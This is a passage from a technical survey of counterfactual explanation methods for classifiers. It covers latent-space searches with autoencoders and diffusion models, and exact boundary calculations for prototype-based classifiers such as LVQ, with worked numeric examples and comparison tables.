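2. Decode $z$, run the classifier on $D(z)$, and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to $z$.
3. Move $z$ a small step against the gradient.
4. Repeat until the classifier assigns $D(z)$ to the target class, then return $D(z)$.

This is essentially the objective of Wachter and colleagues with $D(z)$ in place of $x'$. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) writes both searches as one problem over a variable that a function $g$ maps to an input. The search runs in input space if $g$ is the identity and in latent space if $g$ is a decoder.

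Suppose all real data lie on a parabola, and the decoder maps a single-number code $z$ to the point $(z, z^2)$ on it. The classifier switches class where the two features sum to 3. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, whose code is $z = 1$.

| | Counterfactual | Distance from the input | On the curve of real data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in input space | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | No |
| Search in latent space | (1.30, 1.70) | 0.76 | Yes |

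In input space, the sum rises fastest in the direction $(1, 1)$, and the search goes straight to $(1.5, 1.5)$. A latent search can only move the decoded point along the curve, in the direction $(1, 2z)$, so at the start the second feature grows twice as fast as the first. The class changes where $z + z^2 = 3$, at $z = 1.30$. With a step size of 0.05 and no distance term, gradient steps take $z$ from 1 to 1.15 and then to 1.315, slightly past the boundary. Smaller steps would stop closer to it.

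Staying on the curve makes the change 0.05 longer here. The shorter change leaves the curve to reach $(1.5, 1.5)$. The nearest point on the curve is about $(1.26, 1.59)$, whose features sum to only 2.86, so an autoencoder that returned that point would put the counterfactual back in its original class. Joshi and colleagues drew a similar picture, with a parabola, a straight boundary and an adversarial search that leaves the parabola. They also used xGEMs to detect that a hair-colour classifier relied on gender.

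The example assumes a perfect decoder. A real decoder reproduces even the original input with some error, so the decoded image differs slightly from $x$ in nearly every pixel before the search begins. This makes sparsity hard to achieve. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction $D(E(x))$ as well as with $x$ helps separate the effect of the search from that of the autoencoder.

### REVISE and the trouble with tables

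A year later, much the same team adapted the method to recourse, the changes a person could make to get a better decision. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, began with a constrained problem: find the closest $x'$ that the model accepts and that has a probability density above some threshold $\gamma$. Estimating that density is difficult, so their algorithm, REVISE, searches through the codes of a generative model, usually a VAE, and minimises

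$$\ell\big(f(D(z)), 1\big) + \lambda \, d(x, D(z)),$$

where 1 is the favourable outcome. The weight $\lambda$ is now on the distance instead of the class loss, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps the result closer to the original and can stop it from reaching the boundary at all. The rest is as in xGEMs: encode, take gradient steps, and stop when the decision changes. For features that must stay fixed, such as age, Joshi and colleagues propose a generative model that learns the other features conditional on the fixed ones.

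One test of REVISE used credit-card clients who were predicted to default. For one client, an earlier method for linear models, by Ustun and colleagues, suggested raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. REVISE spread the change over seven features. With a neural network as the classifier, it cut the months overdue from 12 to 0.4 but also cut the latest payment from 80 to 0, an odd change to suggest for avoiding default. It also lowered the largest bill of the past six months to 1,549 and set the latest bill at 2,060, which is impossible because the latest bill is one of those six.

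Joshi and colleagues themselves point out the contradiction in the bills. A decoder learns which values tend to occur together, but nothing forces it to obey an exact rule. They suggest searching in feature space instead, with explicit constraints and a penalty for leaving the manifold, as Dhurandhar and colleagues did. That seems better for tables with known rules between columns.

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), at the bank Capital One, proposed Latent-CF, an even simpler version, as a baseline for other methods. It uses gradient descent in an autoencoder's latent space to bring the classifier's output to a chosen probability.

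### One gradient is sometimes enough

REVISE recomputes the gradient after every step. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, compute it once and follow the same straight line through latent space:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for a finding such as an enlarged heart, and $\lambda$ is the length of the step. Positive values of $\lambda$ exaggerate the features behind the prediction, and negative values remove them. In the parabola example, the gradient of the sum at $z = 1$ is 3, so $z_\lambda = 1 + 3\lambda$, and the class changes at $\lambda = 0.10$. With only one latent dimension, the result is the same as before. With many dimensions, the straight line can miss a nearer boundary that a search would find by recomputing the gradient at each step.

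Cohen and colleagues wanted a method that worked with existing chest X-ray classifiers. Earlier methods mostly relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are hard to train, and some required training the classifier and generator together. Latent Shift needs only a classifier with gradients and an ordinary autoencoder trained separately. Decoding at several values of $\lambda$ gives the frames of a short video in which the heart shrinks or fluid drains from the lungs.

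Large codes produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease, while very small ones lost details such as ribs. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers, judging by eye. Larger codes scored better on how well the changed pixels overlapped with the areas that experts had marked, even though their videos were less useful as explanations.

The useful range of $\lambda$ depends on the decoder, so a small search sets it for each image. The search lowers the bottom of the range in steps of 10, to −1,000 at most. Cohen and colleagues chose the range so that the prediction fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other, because the disease was clearest in videos that removed it. A 30% fall may not change the class, so finding a counterfactual in the strict sense requires continuing until the class changes.

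Their appendix also reports that encoding and decoding an image without any shift lowered predictions by an average of 0.12 for patients with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. For enlarged hearts, one classifier's average prediction fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Part of a shift's apparent effect may therefore come from details that the autoencoder lost. Two radiologists have compared the videos with older kinds of explanation.

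### Sampling around the code

Neither version works if the classifier has no gradients or its owner does not share them. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, use only queries. Their method, C-CHVAE, divides the features into protected ones $x^p$, such as age, and free ones $x^f$, and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the code that changes the prediction:

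$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(D(E(x^f; x^p) + \delta),\, x^p\big) \neq f(x^f, x^p).$$

To find the nearest counterfactual, the method draws random codes from a thin shell around the original code, decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. If none changes the class, it tries the next shell out. Otherwise, it returns the class-changing result whose code is closest to the original. In the parabola example, with shells 0.1 wide, the first three contain no counterfactual. The fourth includes codes from 1.30 to 1.40, all of which change the class. If the search leaves the range of the training codes, it stops and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. Gradient searches such as REVISE have no such stopping rule.

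Measuring distance between latent codes removes the need to define how far apart two occupations are. The VAE models each kind of feature with a suitable distribution, such as a Poisson distribution for the number of late payments, so it doesn't produce negative incomes or counts. It also takes the protected features as input, so they influence which changes the method suggests.

Pawelczyk and colleagues first tried C-CHVAE on three clusters of points, with a classifier that accepted any point whose second feature was above 6. Two earlier methods changed only that feature and moved some points into a corner with no data. C-CHVAE mostly moved points into regions with data. On two credit datasets, its counterfactuals were less often outliers than those of the other methods, by up to 20 percentage points on one dataset. They were also more often connected to real accepted cases.

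C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were also harder to achieve. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured difficulty in percentiles, so moving from the 45th to the 65th percentile of savings counts as 20, and C-CHVAE's counterfactuals tended to require larger shifts. The parabola example involved the same tradeoff, since the realistic point was further away. The number of codes that must be sampled to cover a shell also rises steeply with the number of latent dimensions, so the method suits tables with short codes better than images with long ones.

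### Examples on both sides of the boundary

A single counterfactual shows one way to change an input's class but little about what keeps the input in that class. In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) present ABELE, a method that generates both "exemplars", which the classifier puts in the same class as the input, and "counter-exemplars", which it puts in a different one.

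ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which includes a third network, the discriminator. This network learns to tell codes drawn from the intended distribution from those that the encoder produces, and later filters out invalid codes. An explanation takes five steps:

1. Encode the image.
2. Generate many codes near it with a genetic algorithm, discard those the discriminator scores below 0.5, and decode the rest. The algorithm is set up to find codes on both sides of the boundary.
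3. Ask the classifier for the class of each decoded image.
4. Train a small decision tree to predict these classes from the codes. The path that the original code takes through the tree is a rule for its class. The paths to other classes that break the fewest of its conditions are counterfactual rules.
5. Draw new codes that satisfy each rule and decode them into exemplars and counter-exemplars.

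A rule might require the third latent number to be below 0.8, which means nothing to a reader, so ABELE shows images that satisfy the rule, called exemplars. It also maps the important pixels by taking the median difference between the original image and the exemplars at each pixel.

ABELE only needs to query the classifier, so Guidotti and colleagues could apply it to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradients, as well as to neural networks. They reported better fidelity and stability than existing explainers on three small image datasets. The decoder was weakest on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, where the reconstruction error was 20.3 on the training images and 45.1 on new ones. The tree only approximates the classifier, so a code that satisfies a counterfactual rule may still decode to an image of the original class. Running each counter-exemplar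 through the classifier once more would catch this error.

### Generators that answer in one pass

All of these methods start a new search, or at least compute a new gradient, for every input. One can instead train a network once to turn any input into a counterfactual.

Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEx*, describe a method of this kind, DGCEx, and extend it. DGCEx attaches an autoencoder-shaped generator $G$ to the classifier and freezes the classifier's weights. During training, it pairs each input with every class other than its own and minimises

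$$\alpha \, L_{\text{dist}}\big(x, G(x)\big) + \beta \, L_{\text{class}}\big(y', f(G(x))\big).$$

The first term keeps the output close to the input, and the second moves it into the requested class $y'$. Neither term requires the output to be realistic. Although the generator has the shape of an autoencoder, it is trained to change the class, so it can learn to produce adversarial examples. DA-DGCEx therefore adds a third term to the loss, equal to $\gamma$ times a second autoencoder's error in reconstructing $G(x)$. This second autoencoder is frozen and was trained on real data from all classes.

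This is the penalty Dhurandhar and colleagues used, but applied during training instead of during the search. It has the same weakness because it favours resemblance to the data in general rather than to the new class. Labaien and colleagues tested the method only on handwritten digits.

DGCEx needs the classifier's gradients during training. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this by training the generator using only the black-box model's predictions. The trained generator produces batches of counterfactuals in a single pass.

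*From Search to Sampling* (2025), a later paper on trained generators, argues that earlier methods were never trained to balance validity, proximity and plausibility jointly, and either neglected one of them or relied on a fragile gradient search at the end. The criticism applies to REVISE, but DA-DGCEx has a term for each of those three aims. *FCx* (September 2026) trains a VAE with a seven-part loss that also covers sparsity, the density of nearby data and whether a change is feasible. The extra terms add weights to tune, but the tuning happens only once, before anyone asks for an explanation.

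### Training the classifier and the generator together

The methods so far explain an existing classifier, whereas *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) builds a new one that produces its own counterfactuals. This classifier has layers that turn the input into an internal representation, a predictor that turns this into class probabilities $\hat{p}$, and a conditional VAE that receives both. A conditional VAE gives the class to the decoder separately, so the code $z$ need not contain it. With handwritten digits, $z$ could describe the slant and thickness of the strokes while the class input determines which digit to draw.

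Training adds the classifier's usual loss to the VAE's loss and uses no counterfactuals. To produce a counterfactual, VCNet keeps $z$ and changes the class input. If there are two classes, it gives the other class a probability of 1. If there are more, it swaps the two highest probabilities, so $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ becomes $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. The decoder then draws a different digit in the same "handwriting".

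Guyomard and colleagues compared VCNet with CounterNet, an earlier model that also learns to predict and explain together, and with a version of VCNet whose VAE they trained after the predictor. The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals on six tabular datasets.

| Dataset | VCNet | CounterNet | VCNet, VAE trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| OULAD (online students) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
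| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Student performance | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Titanic | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The last column shows the risk of using the same method on an existing model. Changing the class input produces an example that the VAE associates with the new class, without checking that the classifier assigns it to that class. Joint training aligned the VAE with the classifier, and accuracy was no more than two percentage points below CounterNet's.

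VCNet's counterfactuals were closer than CounterNet's to real examples of the new class on all six datasets, but further from the original on five. On the breast cancer data, the total change was 5.27 for VCNet and 1.51 for CounterNet. Keeping $z$ does not always give the nearest counterfactual. In a test with three artificial classes, random changes to $z$ brought the counterfactual closer to the original for one pair of neighbouring classes. The first version of VCNet also could not hold chosen features fixed. *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2026) adds this in an extension called ImmutableVCNet.

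Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, simplify the classifier so much that no search is needed to find its boundary. GdVAE learns one prototype per class, the average of that class's distribution in latent space, and classifies a code by its distance from the prototypes, with an adjustment for how common each class is. If all classes have the same spread, the boundary between two of them is flat. The score is $s(z) = w^\top z + b$, which is zero at the boundary, and moving the code in any direction $v$ that crosses the boundary reaches a chosen score $\tau$ at

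$$z' = z + \frac{\tau - s(z)}{w^\top v}\, v.$$

A user can specify a probability $p$ instead of a score by setting $\tau = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The choice of $v$ determines whether the counterfactual is local or global. A local counterfactual follows the shortest path to the boundary, $v = w$, or a variant that accounts for the spread of each latent feature. A global counterfactual moves toward the prototype of the other class, which Haselhoff and colleagues call the "counterfactual prototype".

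For example, suppose two equally common classes have the prototypes $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ and the same spread in both dimensions, so the boundary is where the first coordinate is 2. From the code $(1, 2)$, the local counterfactual at the boundary is $(2, 2)$, and the global one is $(2, 1.33)$. The second coordinate has no effect on the class, but the global path changes it, just as prototype guidance did in the earlier two-feature example.

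For a classifier of smiling faces, the global counterfactuals were about six times as far from the original image as the local ones, measured by squared error. They were also less realistic, with a Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, of 129 against 86. However, the classifier's probabilities matched the ones users requested more closely for global counterfactuals, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.81 for local ones. The match is imperfect because the formula is exact only in latent space. Decoding the new code and encoding the resulting image can give a slightly different code, so GdVAE's training penalises that difference.

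This simplicity can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, GdVAE classified 65.1% of images correctly, compared with 69.0% for a black-box model built from the same components. For digits and the gender of faces, the gap was at most 0.3 percentage points.

### Diffusion autoencoders for medical images

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which is a serious drawback when a diagnosis depends on a thin crack in a bone. Diffusion models produce sharper ones. They learn to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into an image over many small steps. A diffusion autoencoder gives each image two codes. A short semantic code describes the image's content, and a noise code, as large as the image, preserves the remaining detail. Changing only the semantic code should alter the content and keep the other details the same.

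Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, train such a model on unlabelled scans, with a semantic code of 512 numbers. They then use labelled scans to train a linear classifier on the codes. Its boundary is the plane $n^\top z + b = 0$, and the counterfactual is the mirror image of the code on the other side:

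$$z' = z - 2\, \frac{n^\top z + b}{\|n\|^2}\, n.$$

The decoder combines $z'$ with the original noise code. In the two-prototype example, reflection would take $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$, twice as far as needed to reach the plane. A scan that the classifier scores as a severe fracture therefore becomes one that it scores as clearly healthy. This makes the difference easy to see, but showing where the decision changes would require stopping at the plane.

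The distance from the plane also measures severity. Atad and colleagues match it to clinical grades with a simple regression, then reverse the calculation to show what a spine would look like at a given grade. This is useful because graded scans are scarce, and only 220 of the 1,248 fractured vertebrae in their data had a grade. The autoencoder also preserved fractures better than a GAN-based alternative, which mostly lost the cavity that marks the fracture.

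The method requires a lot of computation. Training took 12 million steps on one graphics processor, and each explanation needs 250 steps to find the noise code and another 100 to decode. The method also explains only the linear classifier built on the codes, not a network that a hospital already uses.

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) explains an existing classifier by finding directions in a diffusion autoencoder's latent space that change the classifier's decision across a whole dataset. It finds them using queries to the classifier and a single image. *Mediffusion* (2024) instead uses one diffusion model to both classify and generate images. It adds some noise to a scan's code, then removes it while steering towards the opposite diagnosis.

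### Faster and more selective edits in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has extended these methods to other tasks and made them much faster. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains models that predict a number, such as a person's age, rather than a class. It follows the gradient as REVISE does, but changes only the semantic code and penalises the distance between the old and new codes.

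Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replace the learned encoder with a frozen foundation model, such as CLIP, which learned from a large collection of images and captions. Only the diffusion decoder needs training. Their method, DiDAE, splits the code into separate directions $v_k$, ideally one for hair colour, another for make-up and so on. It approximates the classifier by a linear one with weights $w$, then reverses that classifier's score by moving along one direction at a time:

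$$z' = z - 2\, \frac{w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\, v_k.$$

One input therefore yields several counterfactuals, each changed in a different way. When a direction $v_k$ barely affects the classifier, $w^\top v_k$ is close to zero and the step becomes very large, so the result may be far from any real image.

DiDAE produced about 64 counterfactuals a second on an A100 graphics processor, while three of the four gradient-based methods compared with it produced about one every 50 seconds. In a test with artificial images of squares, 17.5% of DiDAE's counterfactuals changed both the classifier's decision and that of a second network trained to imitate the classifier, a check meant to exclude adversarial changes. The best of the three slow methods reached 36%, but DiDAE would still find far more successful counterfactuals in an hour if the failures were discarded.

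*CLEAR* (October 2026) focuses on where an image changes. It starts from a partly noised code, which preserves much of the original image, and guides generation with feedback from a frozen classifier. To keep the background intact, it limits the region it can edit at each step.

Linear classifiers on top of pretrained encoders are convenient to explain, but the explanation can depend heavily on which classifier a developer trains. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (June 2026) kept the encoder fixed and varied only the classifier. The counterfactuals changed even though accuracy hardly did. The distance to the boundary and the amount of real data near it together explained the difference. Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy may therefore lead to different advice for the same person.

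### Choosing between latent search and prototype guidance

Searching the latent space is most attractive when realism depends on many features changing together, as in scans, faces and long signals. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (March 2026), a survey of counterfactuals for time series, reports that latent methods help keep a series coherent over long stretches, which is hard to enforce point by point. It also cautions that abstract latent variables can obscure what a suggested change means. A density model fitted to the latent codes of real data can keep the search away from unusual codes. Prototype guidance is the simpler default when no good decoder is available or when changing only a few named features matters most.

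In the table, "labels" means labels needed to build the explanation method, beyond those used to train an existing classifier.

| Method | Classifier gradients | Labels | What one must train | Cost of one explanation | Choose it over prototype guidance when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGEMs, REVISE | Yes | No | A VAE or similar model | Many gradient steps | Many features must change together and the decoder is good |
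| Latent Shift | Yes, one | No | An ordinary autoencoder | One gradient and several decodings | A video of the change would help, as with X-rays |
| C-CHVAE | No | No | A VAE for mixed data | Many queries | A table has mixed features, some of them fixed, and no obvious distance |
| ABELE | No | No | An adversarial autoencoder | Many queries and a small decision tree | Users need examples on both sides of the boundary |
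| DGCEx, DA-DGCEx | During training | Yes | A generator, plus an autoencoder for DA-DGCEx | One pass | An existing classifier needs instant explanations in large numbers |
| VCNet | Part of joint training | Yes | The classifier and VAE together | One pass | One is building a new classifier for tables |
| GdVAE | Part of joint training | Yes | The classifier and VAE together | A formula and one decoding | One is building a new image classifier and wants to set the confidence |
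| Diffusion autoencoder (Atad and colleagues) | No | Yes, for the linear classifier | A diffusion autoencoder and a linear classifier | About 350 diffusion steps | Fine detail or grades of severity matter and labels are scarce |
| DiDAE | No | Optional, to name the directions | A diffusion decoder and a linear approximation | About 1/64 of a second in large batches | One wants several distinct changes for each of many images |

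## Classifiers made of prototypes, where the boundary can be calculated

Most of the methods so far find the decision boundary by trial, changing an input a little at a time or sampling around it until the classifier's prediction changes. If a classifier gives each input the class of its nearest prototype, the boundary can be calculated instead. The prototypes make up the classifier itself, whereas Van Looveren and Klaise used prototypes to guide a search on any model.

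Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is the main family of methods for training such classifiers. Training moves the prototypes, one or several per class, until the nearest-prototype rule classifies the data well. As Voráček and Hein (2022) note in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, a nearest-neighbour classifier is the special case in which every training example is a prototype. Learned prototypes can be more accurate with far fewer points. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein's 4,000 prototypes classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

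### Why the boundary is flat

Call the prototype nearest to the input $p^+$ and a prototype of another class $p^-$. The boundary between them consists of the points $z$ at equal distance from both:

$$\|z - p^+\|^2 = \|z - p^-\|^2.$$

When one expands the squares, $\|z\|^2$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$2\,\langle z,\, p^- - p^+ \rangle = \|p^-\|^2 - \|p^+\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. This equation is linear in $z$, so the boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in more. It crosses the line between the two prototypes at its midpoint and at right angles. For prototypes at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, the equation becomes $8z_1 = 16$, so the class changes where the first feature is 2.

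With more prototypes, each one has a region of inputs that are closer to it than to any other prototype. The decision boundary is made of the flat pieces where regions of different classes meet, and with enough pieces it can approximate a curve.

Whether the squared term cancels depends on how the model measures distance. Matrix LVQ learns a matrix $\Omega$ and uses the distance $(z - p)^\top \Omega\, (z - p)$, which lets some features, or combinations of features, count for more than others. If all prototypes share one matrix, the squared term still cancels and the boundary is flat, though it may be tilted. If each prototype has its own matrix, the squared terms differ, so they don't cancel and the boundary curves.

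### An exact optimisation

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, used this structure to replace the general search with several small problems. For each prototype $p_i$ of the target class, they solve

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - p_i\|^2 + \epsilon \le \|x' - p_j\|^2$$

for every prototype $p_j$ that does not belong to the target class. They then keep the closest of the resulting points. The small margin $\epsilon$ keeps the counterfactual off the boundary itself. There is always a solution, since $p_i$ satisfies its own constraints, and there is no weight like the $\lambda$ of Wachter and colleagues to tune.

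Because each constraint is linear, standard solvers find the exact optimum quickly. The problem is a linear program if $d$ is a weighted sum of absolute changes and a convex quadratic program if it is the squared Euclidean distance. When each prototype has its own matrix, the constraints may not be convex. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so Artelt and Hammer solved them approximately.

They compared their method with two general-purpose optimisers, using models with three prototypes per class on breast cancer, handwritten digit and house price data. For plain LVQ, their method's average total change was 1.96 on the breast cancer data, compared with 3.26 for the better of the two optimisers. It was 3.99 against 6.51 on the digits, and 3.32 against 3.81 on the houses. Their method was also between 1.5 and 158 times faster. They had first compressed the digits to 10 numbers and the breast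 cancer samples to 5. One reason was that tiny changes to the original features were enough to change the class, which shows that a classifier can have adversarial examples even when its boundary can be calculated.

Constraints such as fixing a feature or limiting its range are easy to add. For example, Artelt and Hammer took a house that the model valued at $160,000 or more and looked for a counterfactual valued below that. They then added the condition that the second floor must not be larger than the first.

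| | Basement | First floor | Second floor | Living area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,120 | 468 | 1,588 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 366 | 1,824 | 2,225 |
| With the added condition | 373 | 1,454 | 1,454 | 3,125 |

The condition prevents a top-heavy house, but the result is still strange. The house gains a basement and nearly doubles in size, yet the model assigns it a lower value. In the last row, the two floors also add up to 217 less than the living area, whereas in the original they equal it. The optimisation finds the model's boundary even where that boundary makes little sense for houses.

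### Three formulas

Kaden and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on prototype-based classifiers, do without an optimiser. They choose one prototype on each side, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and calculate a point on the plane between them. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two prototypes and $u$ the direction from $p^+$ to $p^-$, scaled to length 1. Their three counterfactuals are then:

- **Projection:** $x' = x + \langle m - x,\, u \rangle\, u$. This takes the shortest path to the plane, as GdVAE's local counterfactuals do.
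- **Step towards the other prototype:** $x' = x + \alpha\,(p^- - x)$, with $\alpha = \langle m - x, u \rangle / \langle p^- - x, u \rangle$. This follows the path of GdVAE's global counterfactuals and stops at the plane.
- **Midpoint:** $x' = m$. This ignores the exact position of the input, which Kaden and colleagues suggest for noisy data.

The paper's formula for the midpoint adds an extra $p^+$. This is evidently a mistake, because the text and figure both describe the actual midpoint.

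Suppose the input is $(1, 1)$, its own prototype is $(0, 0)$ and the other class's prototype is $(4, 0)$. Then the midpoint $m$ is $(2, 0)$ and the direction $u$ is $(1, 0)$. The input is 1 unit from the plane, and $\alpha$ is $1/3$.

| | Counterfactual | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Step towards the other prototype | (2, 0.67) | 1.05 |
| Midpoint | (2, 0) | 1.41 |

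As in the GdVAE example, only the shortest path leaves the irrelevant second feature unchanged. Every input with the same two prototypes gets the same midpoint, so the midpoint explains the difference between the prototypes more than the decision on a particular input. Kaden and colleagues applied all three formulas to a 9 that should become a 3 and a 4 that should become a 0. The resulting images, which they present as illustrations without measurements, differed substantially. They let the choice of formula depend on the user's purpose.

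All three points lie exactly on the boundary, where the two prototypes tie, so they need a small further step to change the class. Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, build this step into the formula. Their subject is k-means, which groups unlabelled data around centres and assigns each point to the nearest centre, so the geometry is the same. They require

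$$\|z - p^+\|^2 = \|z - p^-\|^2 + \epsilon\, \|p^- - p^+\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how far to go past the boundary. In the example, this moves the plane from $z_1 = 2$ to $z_1 = 2 + 2\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ turns the projection into $(2.1, 1)$. On small images of digits, the counterfactual at the boundary was a blend of a 0 and a 2, and it became a clear 2 only as $\epsilon$ grew. A point that barely changes the class is therefore a poor picture of the new class, even when the calculation is exact.

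Vardakas and colleagues also let users hold features fixed. If only the second feature of the point $(1, 1)$ may change, their formula has no solution, because changing that feature alone cannot move the point across the plane. By contrast, a search that found nothing might have stopped too early.

On the same flat boundaries, they compared their formula with the k-d tree version of Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided search. The formula took under a thousandth of a second, while the search averaged between 58 and 736 seconds, depending on the dataset and the fixed features. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.35 seconds on breast cancer data, so settings or hardware probably explain much of the search's slowness here. The difference in reliability is more informative. With two features of the Iris flower data held fixed, the search reached the target cluster for only 20% of the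 inputs.

### Why one plane may not be enough

The three formulas use only two prototypes, but the model may have many. Suppose the input's own class has a second prototype at $(2, 3)$. The input is still nearest to $(0, 0)$, so the projection is still $(2, 1)$. That point is 2.24 from both $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ but only 2.00 from $(2, 3)$, so it stays in the original class, and a small step further to the right would not change its class. The other two counterfactuals happen to remain on the boundary. Kaden and colleagues tell users to run every result through the model for this reason.

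Artelt and Hammer's optimisation includes a constraint for $(2, 3)$, so it avoids the error. With the squared Euclidean distance and a negligible margin, it returns $(2, 0.83)$, which is 1.01 from the input.

This failure may be common. Voráček and Hein calculated the nearest plane for each image and checked the projection against every prototype of the image's own class. In their MNIST model, which has 400 prototypes per class, the projection passed for 32.6% of the correctly classified images. In a model of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which has 128 prototypes per class, it passed for 73.0%. For the rest, they solved a quadratic program similar to Artelt and Hammer's. The full calculation took about half a second per image on MNIST and a quarter of a second on CIFAR-10.

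The nearest prototype of another class may also not have the nearest boundary. From $(1, 1)$, the prototype at $(4, 0)$ is 3.16 away and one at $(3.3, 3.3)$ is 3.25 away. But the plane between $(0, 0)$ and $(3.3, 3.3)$ is only 0.92 away, while the plane at $z_1 = 2$ is 1 away. Finding the smallest change therefore requires checking each of the other classes' prototypes.

### Prototypes inside an autoencoder

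The CIFAR-10 model classified only 48.6% of the photographs correctly. Two pictures of the same animal can differ in nearly every pixel, so the distance between their pixel values is a poor indicator of whether they belong to the same class. Comparing their encodings from an autoencoder works better, and the decoder can turn the prototypes back into images.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained an autoencoder and a set of prototypes together. The loss has four terms:

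- the classification error;
- the autoencoder's reconstruction error;
- the distance from each prototype to the nearest training code, which keeps the decoded prototypes realistic;
- the distance from each training code to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data.

On MNIST, Li and colleagues used 15 prototypes in a 40-dimensional latent space. Their network was 99.22% accurate, and a similar network without the decoder or prototypes was 99.23% accurate. On images of cars, where the task was to recognise the viewing angle, the prototype network was 93.5% accurate and the other network 94.2%. When they left out the loss term that ties prototypes to the encodings of training images, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars.

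This network follows the nearest-prototype rule only in a special case, with one prototype per class and fixed weights. Otherwise, it learns how much the squared distance to each prototype should count for or against each class. The terms in $\|z\|^2$ then usually do not cancel, so the boundary between two classes is part of a sphere in latent space. Its equation can still be written down, but the boundary is no longer the plane midway between two prototypes. A prototype also may not belong to a single class. One of the 15 prototypes looks like a 2, but its distance counts more heavily against classes 7 and 8 than against 2.

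In *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024) first trained an autoencoder, then trained a matrix LVQ classifier on its codes, using one shared matrix to keep the boundary flat. With codes of five numbers, the classifier told 0s from 1s with 99.5% accuracy and 2s from 3s with 94.9%. In another test, 0s and 1s formed one class and 2s and 3s the other. With one prototype per class, each decoded prototype looked like two digits superimposed. With two per class, the prototypes separated into individual digits, although the training labels did not distinguish them. Accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.9%, so it would have given little indication that the single prototypes did not resemble any digit. Moving an image's code towards one of those single prototypes would lead to a similarly blended image.

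### What is lost in latent space

A plane midway between two codes in latent space need not be midway between the images they decode to. In the parabola example from the previous section, the decoder maps a code $z$ to $(z, z^2)$. If two prototypes have the codes 0 and 4, the boundary is at $z = 2$, which decodes to $(2, 4)$. That point is 4.5 from the first decoded prototype and 12.2 from the second. Similarly, the smallest change to the code may not be the smallest change to the input. Veen and colleagues leave open how the two distances are related.

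As with GdVAE, encoding the decoded image can also give a slightly different code. A point just past the plane can then end up back in its old class, so one has to check the class of the decoded image as well as that of the code.

Distances in latent space can mislead people about what a model compares. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of an image with prototype patches from the training images. They added noise too faint for people to see, which made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach while still classifying the bird correctly. They also trained networks on data in which the images of half the bird species were compressed. Similarity scores for those species fell sharply on uncompressed test images that looked the same to people. The networks had learned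 to rely on traces of compression, which a displayed prototype would not reveal.

An exact guarantee about codes may also imply little about pixels. Voráček and Hein trained a prototype classifier on the internal features of a fixed image network, using a distance that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The classifier was 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, and they could calculate lower bounds on how far an image's features must move before its predicted class changes. But attacks that altered each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range cut accuracy to 2%. Many points in the feature space also correspond to no image, so the nearest point on a plane may be impossible to display.

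### Exact and approximate knowledge

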